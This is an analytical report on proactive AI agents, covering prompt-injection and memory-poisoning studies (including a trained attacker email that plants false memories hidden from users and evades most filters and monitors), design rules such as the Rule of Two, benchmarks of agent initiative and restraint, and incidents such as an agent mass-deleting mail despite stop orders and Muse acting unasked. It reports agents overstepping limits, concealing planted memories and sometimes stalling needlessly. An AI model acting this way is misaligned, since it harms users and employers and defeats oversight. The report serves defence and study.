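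Better training has made models harder to trick, but they still can't be relied on to resist attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Injections with fixed wording succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When the researchers revised the wording in response to what each agent did, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something in an application, rather than just distort the agent's answer, succeeded much less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. Newer models may resist better, but an agent that answers its own mail gives a patient attacker some of the feedback that made the revised attacks work.

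Even a small failure rate matters when an agent runs all day. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that if a safeguard correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. Suppose an OpenClaw agent met one hostile message at each of its 48 daily heartbeats and resisted 99% of them, with each failure independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in a day would be

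1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 38%.

### Combinations that let an attacker steal data

Restricting everything an agent can do would leave it useless, so designers need to know which abilities are dangerous together. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker's message can direct an agent with all three to send the private data to the attacker, but this kind of theft fails if any one of them is missing.

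An agent can leak data in ways that are hard to spot. Even loading an image from a web address can leak data, because the address itself can contain it. Access to email comes close to giving an agent the whole trifecta, since anyone can write to an inbox, the inbox is full of private messages, and an assistant that manages it can usually reply.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The suppliers fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. That history favours the engineering view, because the repairs that worked removed an ability from the software and did not depend on the model recognising an attack. Willison is scornful of filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He advises people who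 connect tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely, because no supplier can check every set of tools that users put together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
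- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run on its own, and a person or some other reliable check must at least supervise it. Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it also covers an agent that deletes or alters something without sending anything out.

Meta's example is a hypothetical assistant named Email-Bot. The version that fails the rule reads mail from anyone, can search the whole inbox, and can write to any address. A spam message could make it collect private emails and forward them to the spammer. One version that passes reads the same mail and searches the same inbox, but sends messages only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft. A hostile email may still mislead this version, but the assistant cannot send the spammer anything unless a person approves it.

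Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, and that a person may approve a warning without reading it. Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as "a background process where human-in-the-loop is disruptive or ineffective". A proactive agent, such as Meta's own Muse, is this kind of process.

### What acting unasked adds

Someone who gives a chatbot a hostile document has chosen that document, knows roughly what the answer should look like, and may notice if the answer looks wrong. But an always-on agent can open an attacker's email while its user is asleep, and the attacker only needs to know an address that the agent watches.

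Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent that acts unasked. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browsing agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project that the work is done. From that request, one can work out that the agent needs permission to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and to do nothing else in the user's account. OpenClaw's sample instruction "anything urgent in inboxes?" doesn't settle which permissions the agent needs. It could lead to a reply, a payment or no action, so whoever sets the permissions has to allow for everything the agent might reasonably decide to do, and the agent holds all of that authority all the time. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply for the same reason. It relies on the customer who starts a compiler to give it the key to one file, and when a timer starts an agent, there is no customer to do this.

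One possible answer is to grant each permission when a task needs it and withdraw it straight afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum considers this promising but notes that it is less convenient, since much of an agent's value comes from recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

An attack is also harder to recognise when the agent has no stated task. Users often want an agent to act on instructions it finds while working. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising one issue, learns that it depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. They would distinguish this from a harmful injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changed the task. But a proactive agent may have had no particular task before it read the message, as in Dana's case, where the message created the task. There is then little to compare the change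 with.

Memory can then carry the effect of a message into later sessions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, give the example of an email that appears to come from a colleague and recommends a particular version of a program. The agent reads the email while checking mail in the background and stores the recommendation. When the user asks for that program days later, the agent installs the recommended version. The user never saw the email, and the agent's notes may not record where the advice came from. This is a problem for the Rule of Two, which applies within a session. A new session that reads no outside mail seems to lack property A, but it may load notes that an attacker wrote the week before.

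### Tests of attacks that need no action from the user

In March 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested whether false information could spread this way without any hidden instruction. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and set five OpenClaw agents to read it during heartbeats. All five ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had different personalities written into their settings. The false posts recommended software versions with known security holes, promoted risky financial products, or cited academic papers that did not exist. The researchers then gave each agent a related task and counted how often it acted on the false information.

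When a post appeared to come from a moderator and every comment agreed with it, the agent with the "bold" personality was misled in 61% of runs in the same session, and the sceptical agent in 17%. Agreement among the comments had more effect than the moderator's status, and an attacker with several accounts can easily fake agreement.

The effect lasted into a new session only if the user had asked the agent to save what it had learned. Without such a request, the agents stored none of the false posts. With the most explicit request, they stored 91% and were misled in 76% of later sessions, but the researchers had directed these agents to the false post. When the false post was one of twenty in a feed, agents given the same request stored it in 29% of runs and were later misled in 18%. The researchers used a January version of OpenClaw, whose developers have since changed how it keeps heartbeat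 records. The experiment shows that ordinary misinformation can enter an agent's memory and mislead it later, but the highest figures overstate how often that would happen in normal use.

The team's next attack was stronger and did not need a request to save anything. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a single email that would plant a false memory. The attacker could not watch the target agent or send a second attempt. The researchers put the email among harmless ones in a real mail system and tested 56 cases held out of training. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, showed the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a later session. They ran every case twice, once with a user asking the agent to deal with the mail and once as a scheduled background check.

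| Model | Who started the run | False memory stored | Hidden from the user | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Schedule | 96% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | User | 95% | 82% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Schedule | 73% | 73% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | User | 52% | 52% | 48% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Schedule | 95% | 95% | 79% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | User | 98% | 21% | 21% |

Attacks on all three models worked better when the agent ran unattended. GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory about as often whether or not a user was present, but a user who was present could see it happen. MiniMax-M2.5 was especially likely to reveal the attack because it tends to include its working in its replies. Sonnet 4.6 also stored fewer false memories when a user had started the run. Simple handwritten attacks never worked against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so the high success rates required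 a specially trained attacker.

Zhang and colleagues also had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, this cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 2%. The agent still stored the false memory in 68% of cases, but it told the user. An organisation could also require such reports from background runs, although somebody would have to read them. Automatic defences did worse. A filter that inspected incoming mail missed 92% of the hostile messages, and a monitor that reviewed the agent's actions missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% on Anthropic's Claude Code software. The researchers assumed that the email gets past the spam filter and that users do not inspect their agent's memory files. The second assumption seems right for most people, but a company's mail filters would stop some of these messages.

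Agents can also be attacked through "skills", the add-on packages that give them new abilities. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) examines tampered skills, which can leave files behind to affect a later session. The full attack succeeded in 44% to 79% of tests, depending on the type of harm. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams successfully attacked agents within ten days in July, with targets ranging from Anthropic's browser assistant to an agent's memory. Outside the laboratory, the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

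### Mistakes made with the right permissions

All of these attacks involve someone who wants to misuse the agent. An agent that nobody has tampered with can still misjudge what its user wants, and correct permissions will not prevent that. Dana's agent needed to search files and write to clients to do its job. The version of the Rule of Two that allows messages to trusted recipients would not have helped, because the client was a trusted recipient. Krebs on Security reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it mass-delete messages from her inbox. Her account involves no attacker, and the agent had permission to delete mail.

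Engineers can answer that a limit on authority works whatever the cause. If Yue's agent had been able to archive messages but not delete them, she could have recovered them all, even if it had misjudged every one. If Dana's agent had been able to open only the folder for that client's project, it could not have sent the firm's margins, whether the client's email was honest or an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

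The argument for limiting an agent's authority is persuasive, but limits protect an organisation only from the actions they block. A useful agent must be allowed to do some things that could go wrong, and a single email to the wrong person can cause serious, irreversible harm. Tighter limits reduce that risk but also make the agent less useful.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to agents. That weakens the case both for borrowing insider programmes wholesale and for relying on ordinary access management, which usually assumes that the person behind an account has a known job and can explain a strange request. The agencies' behaviour category includes agents that misread a person's intent or act differently under test, and a permission check detects neither. They accordingly recommend some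 measures that an insider-risk team would recognise, such as comparing an agent's activity with its normal pattern and trusting it less after an anomaly. They also write that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat". Because an agent can misread intent, how much authority it can safely keep depends partly on how well it judges what its user wants.

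## How well agents judge what a person wants done

An agent that infers its user's goals will sometimes be wrong, so it has to decide how sure it must be before it acts. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) addresses this problem using LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook. LookOut read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment for her to check. The rule behind those choices also works for an agent built on a language model, and it sets a standard for how accurate the agent needs to be.

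### How sure an agent should be before it acts

Horvitz compares four outcomes: the user either has the goal or does not, and in each case the software either acts or does not. A simplified version of his rule needs three quantities:

- **p** is the probability that the goal is real.
- **B** is the benefit of acting, compared with doing nothing, if the goal is real.
- **C** is the cost of acting, compared with doing nothing, if it is not.

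Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It therefore beats doing nothing when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (B + C).

Two examples with illustrative numbers show how much the threshold can vary. Suppose a calendar entry is worth 5 to the user if she wants it, and having to delete it is a loss of 1 if she doesn't. The threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17, so the agent should add the entry if there is more than about a 17% chance that she wants it. Now suppose sending a file to a client is also worth 5 if she wants it sent, but disclosing it by mistake is a loss of 500. The threshold is 500 ÷ 505, or about 0.99. An agent that is 95% sure that she wants each action should add the entry but not send the file.

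The agent can also ask first. Asking costs q, the price of interrupting the user, whether or not she has the goal. If she answers correctly, the agent still gains B when the goal is real and avoids C when it is not, so asking is worth pB − q. It beats doing nothing when p exceeds q ÷ B. Acting straight away beats asking when the expected cost of a mistake, (1 − p)C, is smaller than q, which means when p exceeds 1 − q ÷ C. With q at 0.5, again an illustrative figure, the agent should behave as follows:

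| Action | Do nothing | Ask first | Act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a calendar entry | p below 0.10 | p from 0.10 to 0.50 | p above 0.50 |
| Send a file to a client | p below 0.10 | p from 0.10 to 0.999 | p above 0.999 |

An agent that can ask should therefore act on its own less often, even with calendar entries. But if q rises to 1, asking about a calendar entry is never better than adding it, because the question is then as bad for the user as a wrong entry. For the file, asking remains the right choice at almost any level of confidence. This assumes that the user reads the question and answers it correctly, but people who receive many questions may not.

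Horvitz values each outcome "for the user", and LookOut let its user adjust the values. That was reasonable for LookOut, because its typical mistake was to distract the user with an unneeded calendar. An agent at work can also harm the employer. The leak of Dana's spreadsheet might do 5 units of harm to her, through embarrassment, and 495 to the firm. An agent that counted only the harm to Dana would act once the probability that she wanted the action reached 0.5 (5 ÷ 10), although the threshold is 0.99 when the harm to the firm is included. If the agent could ask first, it would stop asking at 0.9 instead of 0.999.

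Leaving out part of the cost lowers the threshold whatever the numbers, because C ÷ (B + C) rises as C rises. Leaving out the employer's share of the benefit raises it, but a prompt reply to a client is seldom worth as much to a firm as keeping its costs and margins confidential. An agent can therefore judge its user's wishes perfectly and still take risks that her employer would refuse.

A language model need not calculate any of these numbers. As Horvitz points out, designers or users can choose a threshold themselves, and their choice implies a view of how bad each kind of mistake would be. Testing is the practical way to find out how sure current agents must be before they act.

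### Finding the work and carrying it out

Microsoft's *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, November 2026) is the test closest to an office agent's job. It simulated six months at a company, with mail, chats, documents and business records that agreed with one another. It then gave an agent one employee's workspace, as it stood on a particular day, without telling the agent what to do.

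The agent first worked with read-only access and listed the tasks the employee still had to do. For each task it correctly identified, it started a new session in which it could send messages, edit files and change business records. Software compared the changes it made with the outcome that the company's records and rules required. The agent's own account of its success had very little effect on the score, and a task it never found scored zero. The researchers ran 17 models three times each on the same 120 tasks.

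In the table below, recall is the share of real tasks that the agent found. Precision is the share of the tasks it listed that were outstanding and the employee's to do, excluding finished items that it correctly marked as finished. Execution is the average score on the tasks it found.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Execution | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.739 | 0.698 |
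| Claude Opus 5 | 0.691 | 0.975 | 0.698 | 0.680 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.605 | 0.941 | 0.676 | 0.635 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.904 | 0.989 | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.321 | 0.503 | 0.471 | 0.234 |

Weaker models fail mainly at finding the tasks. Most items in a workspace require nothing from its owner, because they are requests someone has already answered, requests addressed to a colleague, or background documents. To pick out the real tasks, a model has to track who asked whom for what and whether anyone has replied. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed about 60 of the 120 tasks in each run and wrongly took on 71 requests addressed to colleagues. The missed tasks accounted for nearly two thirds of the marks it lost.

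The five strongest models failed to spot only three to nine tasks per run, so they lost most of their marks in carrying tasks out. Carrying out a task leaves less room for error than spotting it, because the agent has to change exactly the right records, include the right content and reach the right people. Opus 5.5, for example, shared one document with a colleague instead of with three outside contacts. Work in business systems such as finance and customer support made up about 40% of the tasks but around half of the marks these models lost.

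Models in the middle of the ranking often found a task and then stopped to ask about it. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best recall but came seventh because it asked a question or reported that it was stuck on 41% of the tasks it attempted. The questions were mostly unnecessary in this test. On three tasks where GPT-6.1 Sol stopped every time, Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine attempts. But the researchers had authorised every change in advance, so a question could only lose marks. In a real company, asking before sending a file would often be the right choice under Horvitz's rule, so the end-to-end ranking is not a reliable guide to safety for a manager choosing an agent.

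GPT-5.6 Sol had the best precision, 0.947, which is well above the illustrative threshold for a calendar entry but below the 0.99 threshold for sending a file. The comparison is rough, because precision is an average and an agent may be much surer of some tasks than others. Precision also covers only part of what the agent has to get right. Dana's agent would have counted as a success at the first stage, because it correctly noticed that someone owed the client numbers, but it then sent the wrong spreadsheet. Across all models, 15% of attempted tasks ended with the right target but wrong or incomplete content, and another 10% with the wrong record, audience or channel.

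The false alarms are also worrying for security. Of the 1,663 that Chen and colleagues counted, 60% reopened a request that someone had already answered and 28% took on a colleague's request. Nearly all the records the agents cited existed, so the agents had mostly misjudged real evidence. Opus 5 came second overall despite about 53 false alarms per run, 17 of them involving colleagues' requests. The false alarms did not reduce its end-to-end score because the researchers let agents carry out only the tasks they had correctly identified. Outside the simulation, an agent that reopened a settled invoice could pay it twice.

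### Unstated needs on phones and in offices

Earlier tests were narrower, and many of the models they used are now out of date. Nathani and colleagues ran seven models on 143 tasks in PARE, the simulated phone described earlier. The best two, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, achieved the user's goal about 42% of the time. Claude made a proposal on 13% of its turns, and the simulated user accepted 78% of its proposals. GPT-5 made proposals more often, on 28% of its turns, and had 70% of them accepted.

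The agents were also inconsistent. Claude succeeded at least once in four attempts on 61% of the tasks, but all four times on only 18%. An organisation that tries out an agent once on each task could therefore greatly overestimate its reliability. The assistant also sees more of a new email than the user's alert shows, so it may propose a meeting before she knows why she would want one. The simulated user set aside about 18% of Claude's proposals to look for more information.

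*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on office work using PROBE, a set of 1,000 artificial cases. Each case contained around 80 documents and one hidden problem, such as an overdue review. The model had to find the problem, choose the right action from about 25, and fill in the details. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, at 40%. Once a model had identified the problem, it picked the wrong action only about a tenth of the time. Models had more trouble working out what had gone wrong and who was involved. Even Opus 4.1 named the wrong person in nearly half of the cases where it misidentified the problem. Every case contained a problem, so the test did not measure whether a model can recognise when to do nothing. *Beyond Reactivity* calls deciding when to act an unsolved problem.

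*π-Bench* (2026) tests agents that work with the same person over many sessions. Its 100 tasks are divided among five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a trainee lawyer. Most tasks start with a vague request and have several requirements that the user has not mentioned. The proactivity score is the share of those requirements that the agent either meets unprompted or asks about before the user has to explain them. A separate completeness score measures the finished work. Nine models scored 43.1 to 67.0 for proactivity and 52.1 to 67.6 for completeness.

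When agents handled legal matters and handovers, they completed 84% of the checklist but anticipated only 38% of the unstated needs. They could draft the document, but the user had to point out missing papers and unfinished steps. *π-Bench* gives equal credit to a correct guess and a well-aimed question, whereas Chen and colleagues treat most questions as failures. Two agents with equally good judgement could therefore rank differently on the two tests just because one asks more questions.

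In the same experiment, removing earlier related sessions lowered agents' proactivity by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by only 2.5. An organisation that wipes its agents' memory to remove planted falsehoods should therefore expect the agents to anticipate less of what staff want, and staff to have to explain more.

### When the agent should hold back

People can judge better than a checklist can whether unrequested help is welcome. Pei, Wang and colleagues (*HALO*, October 2026) had 20 trained annotators assess 8,000 responses from ten models to 400 invented scenarios in everyday life, including work. A model could do nothing, alert the user, prepare something for them, or take an action with outside effects. The annotators accepted 72.88% of the responses from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ten, and 69.75% of those from Claude Opus 5.5.

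Of the responses that annotators rejected, 61.20% were premature, excessive or both. Among the unacceptable actions that were well timed, about three quarters went beyond what the evidence or the person's permission supported. In one scenario, a stored authorisation allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent exactly that. Opus 5.5 had also read the restriction, but it added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning. Those details would make most messages more useful, but the authorisation didn't allow them.

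Intervening less often does not always help. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of models at the same points in the same scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and annotators accepted its responses 15 points less often. But Qwen 3.8 27B intervened much more often than a smaller Qwen model, and annotators accepted its responses 14 points more often. The smaller model had missed chances to help or helped too little.

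The models also judged better when they had read more. Annotators accepted 59% of alerts from models that had opened the relevant records or files, and 41% of alerts from models that had not. Adjusting for differences between models and situations reduced the gap to about 9 points. This makes least privilege harder to apply, because restricting what an agent can read limits what it can leak but may also make it misjudge what people want.

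Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents recognise when they should not carry out a request. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, and the other version differs by a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing tool or a conflict between two records. An agent earns credit only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% of the time when they should not.

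Some agents noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them. When the warning sign emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's output.

Under Horvitz's rule, an agent should be more certain before acting when a mistake would do more harm, but Liu and colleagues found no sign that models behave this way. The models held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and on 61.8% of those that only called for a report. An agent that adjusted its caution to the stakes should have done better on the first group. The comparison does not measure the models' thresholds exactly, because the two groups of tasks differ in other ways and a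 wrong report can also do harm. Newer models may behave differently. Successive Claude and Gemini models had become better at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting and worse at holding back.

### What the scores leave out

Most of these tests measure how helpful an agent is. They penalise some unwanted actions, but the penalty seldom depends on how much harm the action would do, whether anyone could undo it, or whether the agent had permission.

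| Test | What earns credit | What an unwanted action costs |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBuddy, by Chen and colleagues | Finding a task and making the required change | A false alarm lowers precision only; changing an unrelated record fails a business-system task |
| PARE, by Nathani and colleagues | Achieving the user's goal | An unwanted proposal lowers the acceptance rate |
| PROBE, by Pasternak and colleagues | Finding the problem and choosing the right action | A wrong action scores zero, however harmful it would be |
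| *π-Bench* | Meeting or asking about unstated needs, and completing the work | No separate penalty |
| HALO, by Pei and colleagues | A response that an annotator accepts | The annotator rejects it, whether or not anyone could undo it |
| AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues | Acting and holding back correctly on the same pair | The agent fails the pair, whatever the size of the loss |

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in rewarding initiative. It tests whether a chatbot volunteers something useful, including after the user has signalled that the task is finished. For example, someone about to load equipment into a car might be advised to pack it in reverse order of installation. A reply that only does what the user asked fails, so the model never gains by holding back. People preferred the extra help in 80% of the comparisons where they had a preference. In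 a conversation, unwanted advice usually wastes a minute at worst, but a company that used the same score to train an agent with access to accounts would reward initiative without teaching the agent when to stop.

The researchers acknowledge some of these gaps. Nathani and colleagues suggest adding a banking app to the tests, because wrong interventions there would do much more harm. Pei and colleagues note that some actions can be harder to reverse than others in the same category. Until the tests account for how harmful and reversible mistakes are, an organisation cannot use an agent's score to decide how much authority it can safely have.

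### How often agents exceed a request

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents do things that nobody authorised. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, they gave agents harmless tasks and looked for actions outside those tasks, such as deleting unrelated files or wiping an old backup of passwords. The study covered four products and 500 scenarios in about 7,500 runs, according to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

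Claude Code never overstepped in the paired scenarios when the request spelled out what it was authorised to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed only that statement. Qu and colleagues warn test designers that an agent may be matching its actions to the stated limits without working out for itself where the task ends. The result is also mildly encouraging for employers, since a written limit seems to help. But a proactive agent that wakes on a timer receives no request, so someone has to write the limit into its standing instructions in advance.

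Product design also matters. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports substantially higher rates for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which let the agent continue by itself, than for OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

Two other tests put the overall rate at about one in five. *SNARE* (2026) combined four coding agents with five models and found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks, based on 10,000 runs. In one data migration, four different pairings of agent and model all leaked live passwords or keys. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents went beyond what their users had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The two figures are probably close by coincidence, because the tasks and definitions differ. The scenarios in *SNARE* were also designed to provoke overeager behaviour, so its figure does not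 estimate the rate in ordinary work.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, how often an agent finished its task was unrelated to how often it overstepped, so a firm can't assume that the most capable agent will also be the best at staying within its limits. Agents also overstepped about as often when doing so caused direct harm to safety or privacy as when it did not. This agrees with the AgentAbstain result and suggests that agents do not reliably become more careful when a mistake would do more harm.

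Researchers could compare what each of these agents did with what it had been asked to do. *OverAct* (2026) counts any tool use that the user's words do not call for as an excess. If someone asks a banking agent to check her balance, for example, it has no reason to open anything else. This strict definition makes results easy to reproduce, but the researchers accept that users may welcome some of the extra actions. It would also count everything a proactive agent did as an excess, because nobody had asked for anything.

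*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a definition that would transfer better, based on what a reasonable user would understand herself to have authorised. The paper scores how far the agent went beyond that separately from how serious the consequences were, including whether anyone could reverse them. These two measures are close to what Horvitz's rule requires an agent to weigh.

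*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses a different problem: an agent may overstep because it has no other way to do its job. Each of its 648 cases offers a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that the agent has no authority to use, so an agent that takes the shortcut oversteps unnecessarily. This test would suit an office agent well, provided the employer decides which routes are permitted, since Dana might gladly let her agent search every folder in the firm to save herself an afternoon's work.

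## What has caused the harm so far: mistakes, hijacking or the model's own choices

If the insider view is right, trouble should come mainly from an agent's own judgement, whereas on the engineering view it should come mainly from broad access combined with a careless setting or text written by a stranger. The cases that came to light up to November 2026 allow only a rough test of these expectations, because most rest on one party's account, often that of the victim or the agent's maker.

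*Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misbehaving AI agents, rates each incident on how certain it is that an agent performed the action and, separately, on how certain the cause is. Separate ratings are useful for most of the cases below, where people agree on what the agent did but not on why.

### Mistakes and careless settings

The best-known mistake happened in Summer Yue's inbox. Her OpenClaw agent, which ran on a Mac mini, had worked well for weeks on a small practice inbox. In February 2026 she moved it to her real one, where it could search and delete mail. According to her post, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Her screenshots show the agent running bulk commands, including one to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" apart from messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what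 it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

Yue blamed compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the program replaces the older part with a summary. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction to "confirm before acting", which existed only as text in the conversation.

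That diagnosis may be incomplete. Another user on X suggested that Yue had given the agent other instructions to take the initiative. She replied that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She called the episode a "rookie mistake". The agent's later messages included an apology and a statement that it had saved a permanent rule to get approval first. A saved rule should last longer than a remark in a conversation, but it only works if the model follows it.

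The evidence for all this is Yue's own posts and screenshots. Windows Central wrote that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* uses the weaker wording "reportedly tried to delete". Yue had asked the agent to review the inbox, and its mistake was to go beyond that request, as the overeager coding agents did in tests.

Muse's unrequested messages were a closer example of an agent acting unasked. One Meta employee was chatting with Muse about the weather and tides for fishing when it added that he had $2,722.58 at one bank and $5,899.57 at another. He had never told Muse anything about his banking and feared the balances belonged to someone else. Other staff received messages about a childcare request they had not made and products they had not ordered. Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts describing things Muse had done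 without being asked, and some employees suspected it was mixing up people's accounts.

A member of Meta's superintelligence team gave a different explanation in early November, saying that built-in prompts push Muse to engage its users between sessions and that the model seemed to be inventing messages in response. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports him adding that the inventions "bias towards the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. Meta's spokesperson said that many of the messages were hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up, and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real.

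Meta's explanation is plausible, because a model can easily invent a bank balance and this employee had connected no bank. But Meta also has a strong reason to prefer it, since leaking one customer's finances to another would be far worse. If the explanation is right, the fault began with the trigger. OpenClaw's heartbeat lets the model report that nothing needs attention. A prompt that asks for engagement makes it harder for the model to say nothing, so a model with nothing useful to report may make something up. Better judgement about what the user wants would not fully solve the problem, because such a message also serves the company's goal of getting people to use the app.

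Hallucination cannot explain the reminder about a Signal message, because Reuters and its testers confirmed that Muse could read such messages. Meta later said that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications, and that Mac users must confirm the relevant permissions twice (Ma, 2026, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation'*), but an employee had found the Android permission on by default. Meta also pointed out that its staff test versions of Muse that differ from the public one, which might explain the conflict. Constantin notes that the same requests failed on an iPhone. The agent was the same on each device, so what it could read probably depended on what the operating system allowed.

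Some of Muse's actions were harder to undo than a message. One employee said it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. In September a user named Matt Robb let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. It agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a time for collection. Muse told Robb about this after the buyer had come to his building and waited.

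David Singleton of Meta replied that the company had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, points out that this does not settle what happened to Robb. Muse may have exceeded its permission, or Robb may have approved something broader than he realised. The second possibility should worry an employer just as much, because a log would show a valid approval for an action the user never meant to allow.

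In March 2026 an agent contributed to a data exposure inside Meta. An engineer used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and an employee followed it. For more than two hours, engineers without authorisation could see large amounts of company and user data. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

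This incident is better documented than most of these cases. The Information broke the story after seeing internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". The agent, which the headline called "rogue", only posted a message. A person made the change that exposed the data. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent had needed no privileged access, only "a human to trust its output".

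Limiting which files the agent could open would therefore not have helped. Removing its ability to post might have, although the engineer could have read the same bad advice and passed it on. A check on the change itself would have been more reliable, and would also catch bad advice from a colleague.

Exposed control panels are a simpler kind of error, in which the model's judgement plays no part. Other researchers soon found far more open OpenClaw panels than the hundreds that Jamieson O'Reilly had reported:

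| Source of the count | Date | Instances reachable from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, which scans the internet | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 |
| SecurityScorecard, a security-ratings company | Early 2026 | 40,214, of which 23,505 had active control panels |
| Live checks cited in *ASTELD* | Late March 2026 | More than 500,000, of which over 15,000 had known flaws that let an attacker run code |

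These counts used different methods, so they do not form a trend. SecurityScorecard first searched for the panels' page titles and found 24,034. By the time it finished its report, it had found 40,214 by searching for the small icon that a site shows in a browser tab, according to Techzine. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 reachable instances, but most still required a token before a visitor could see or do anything.

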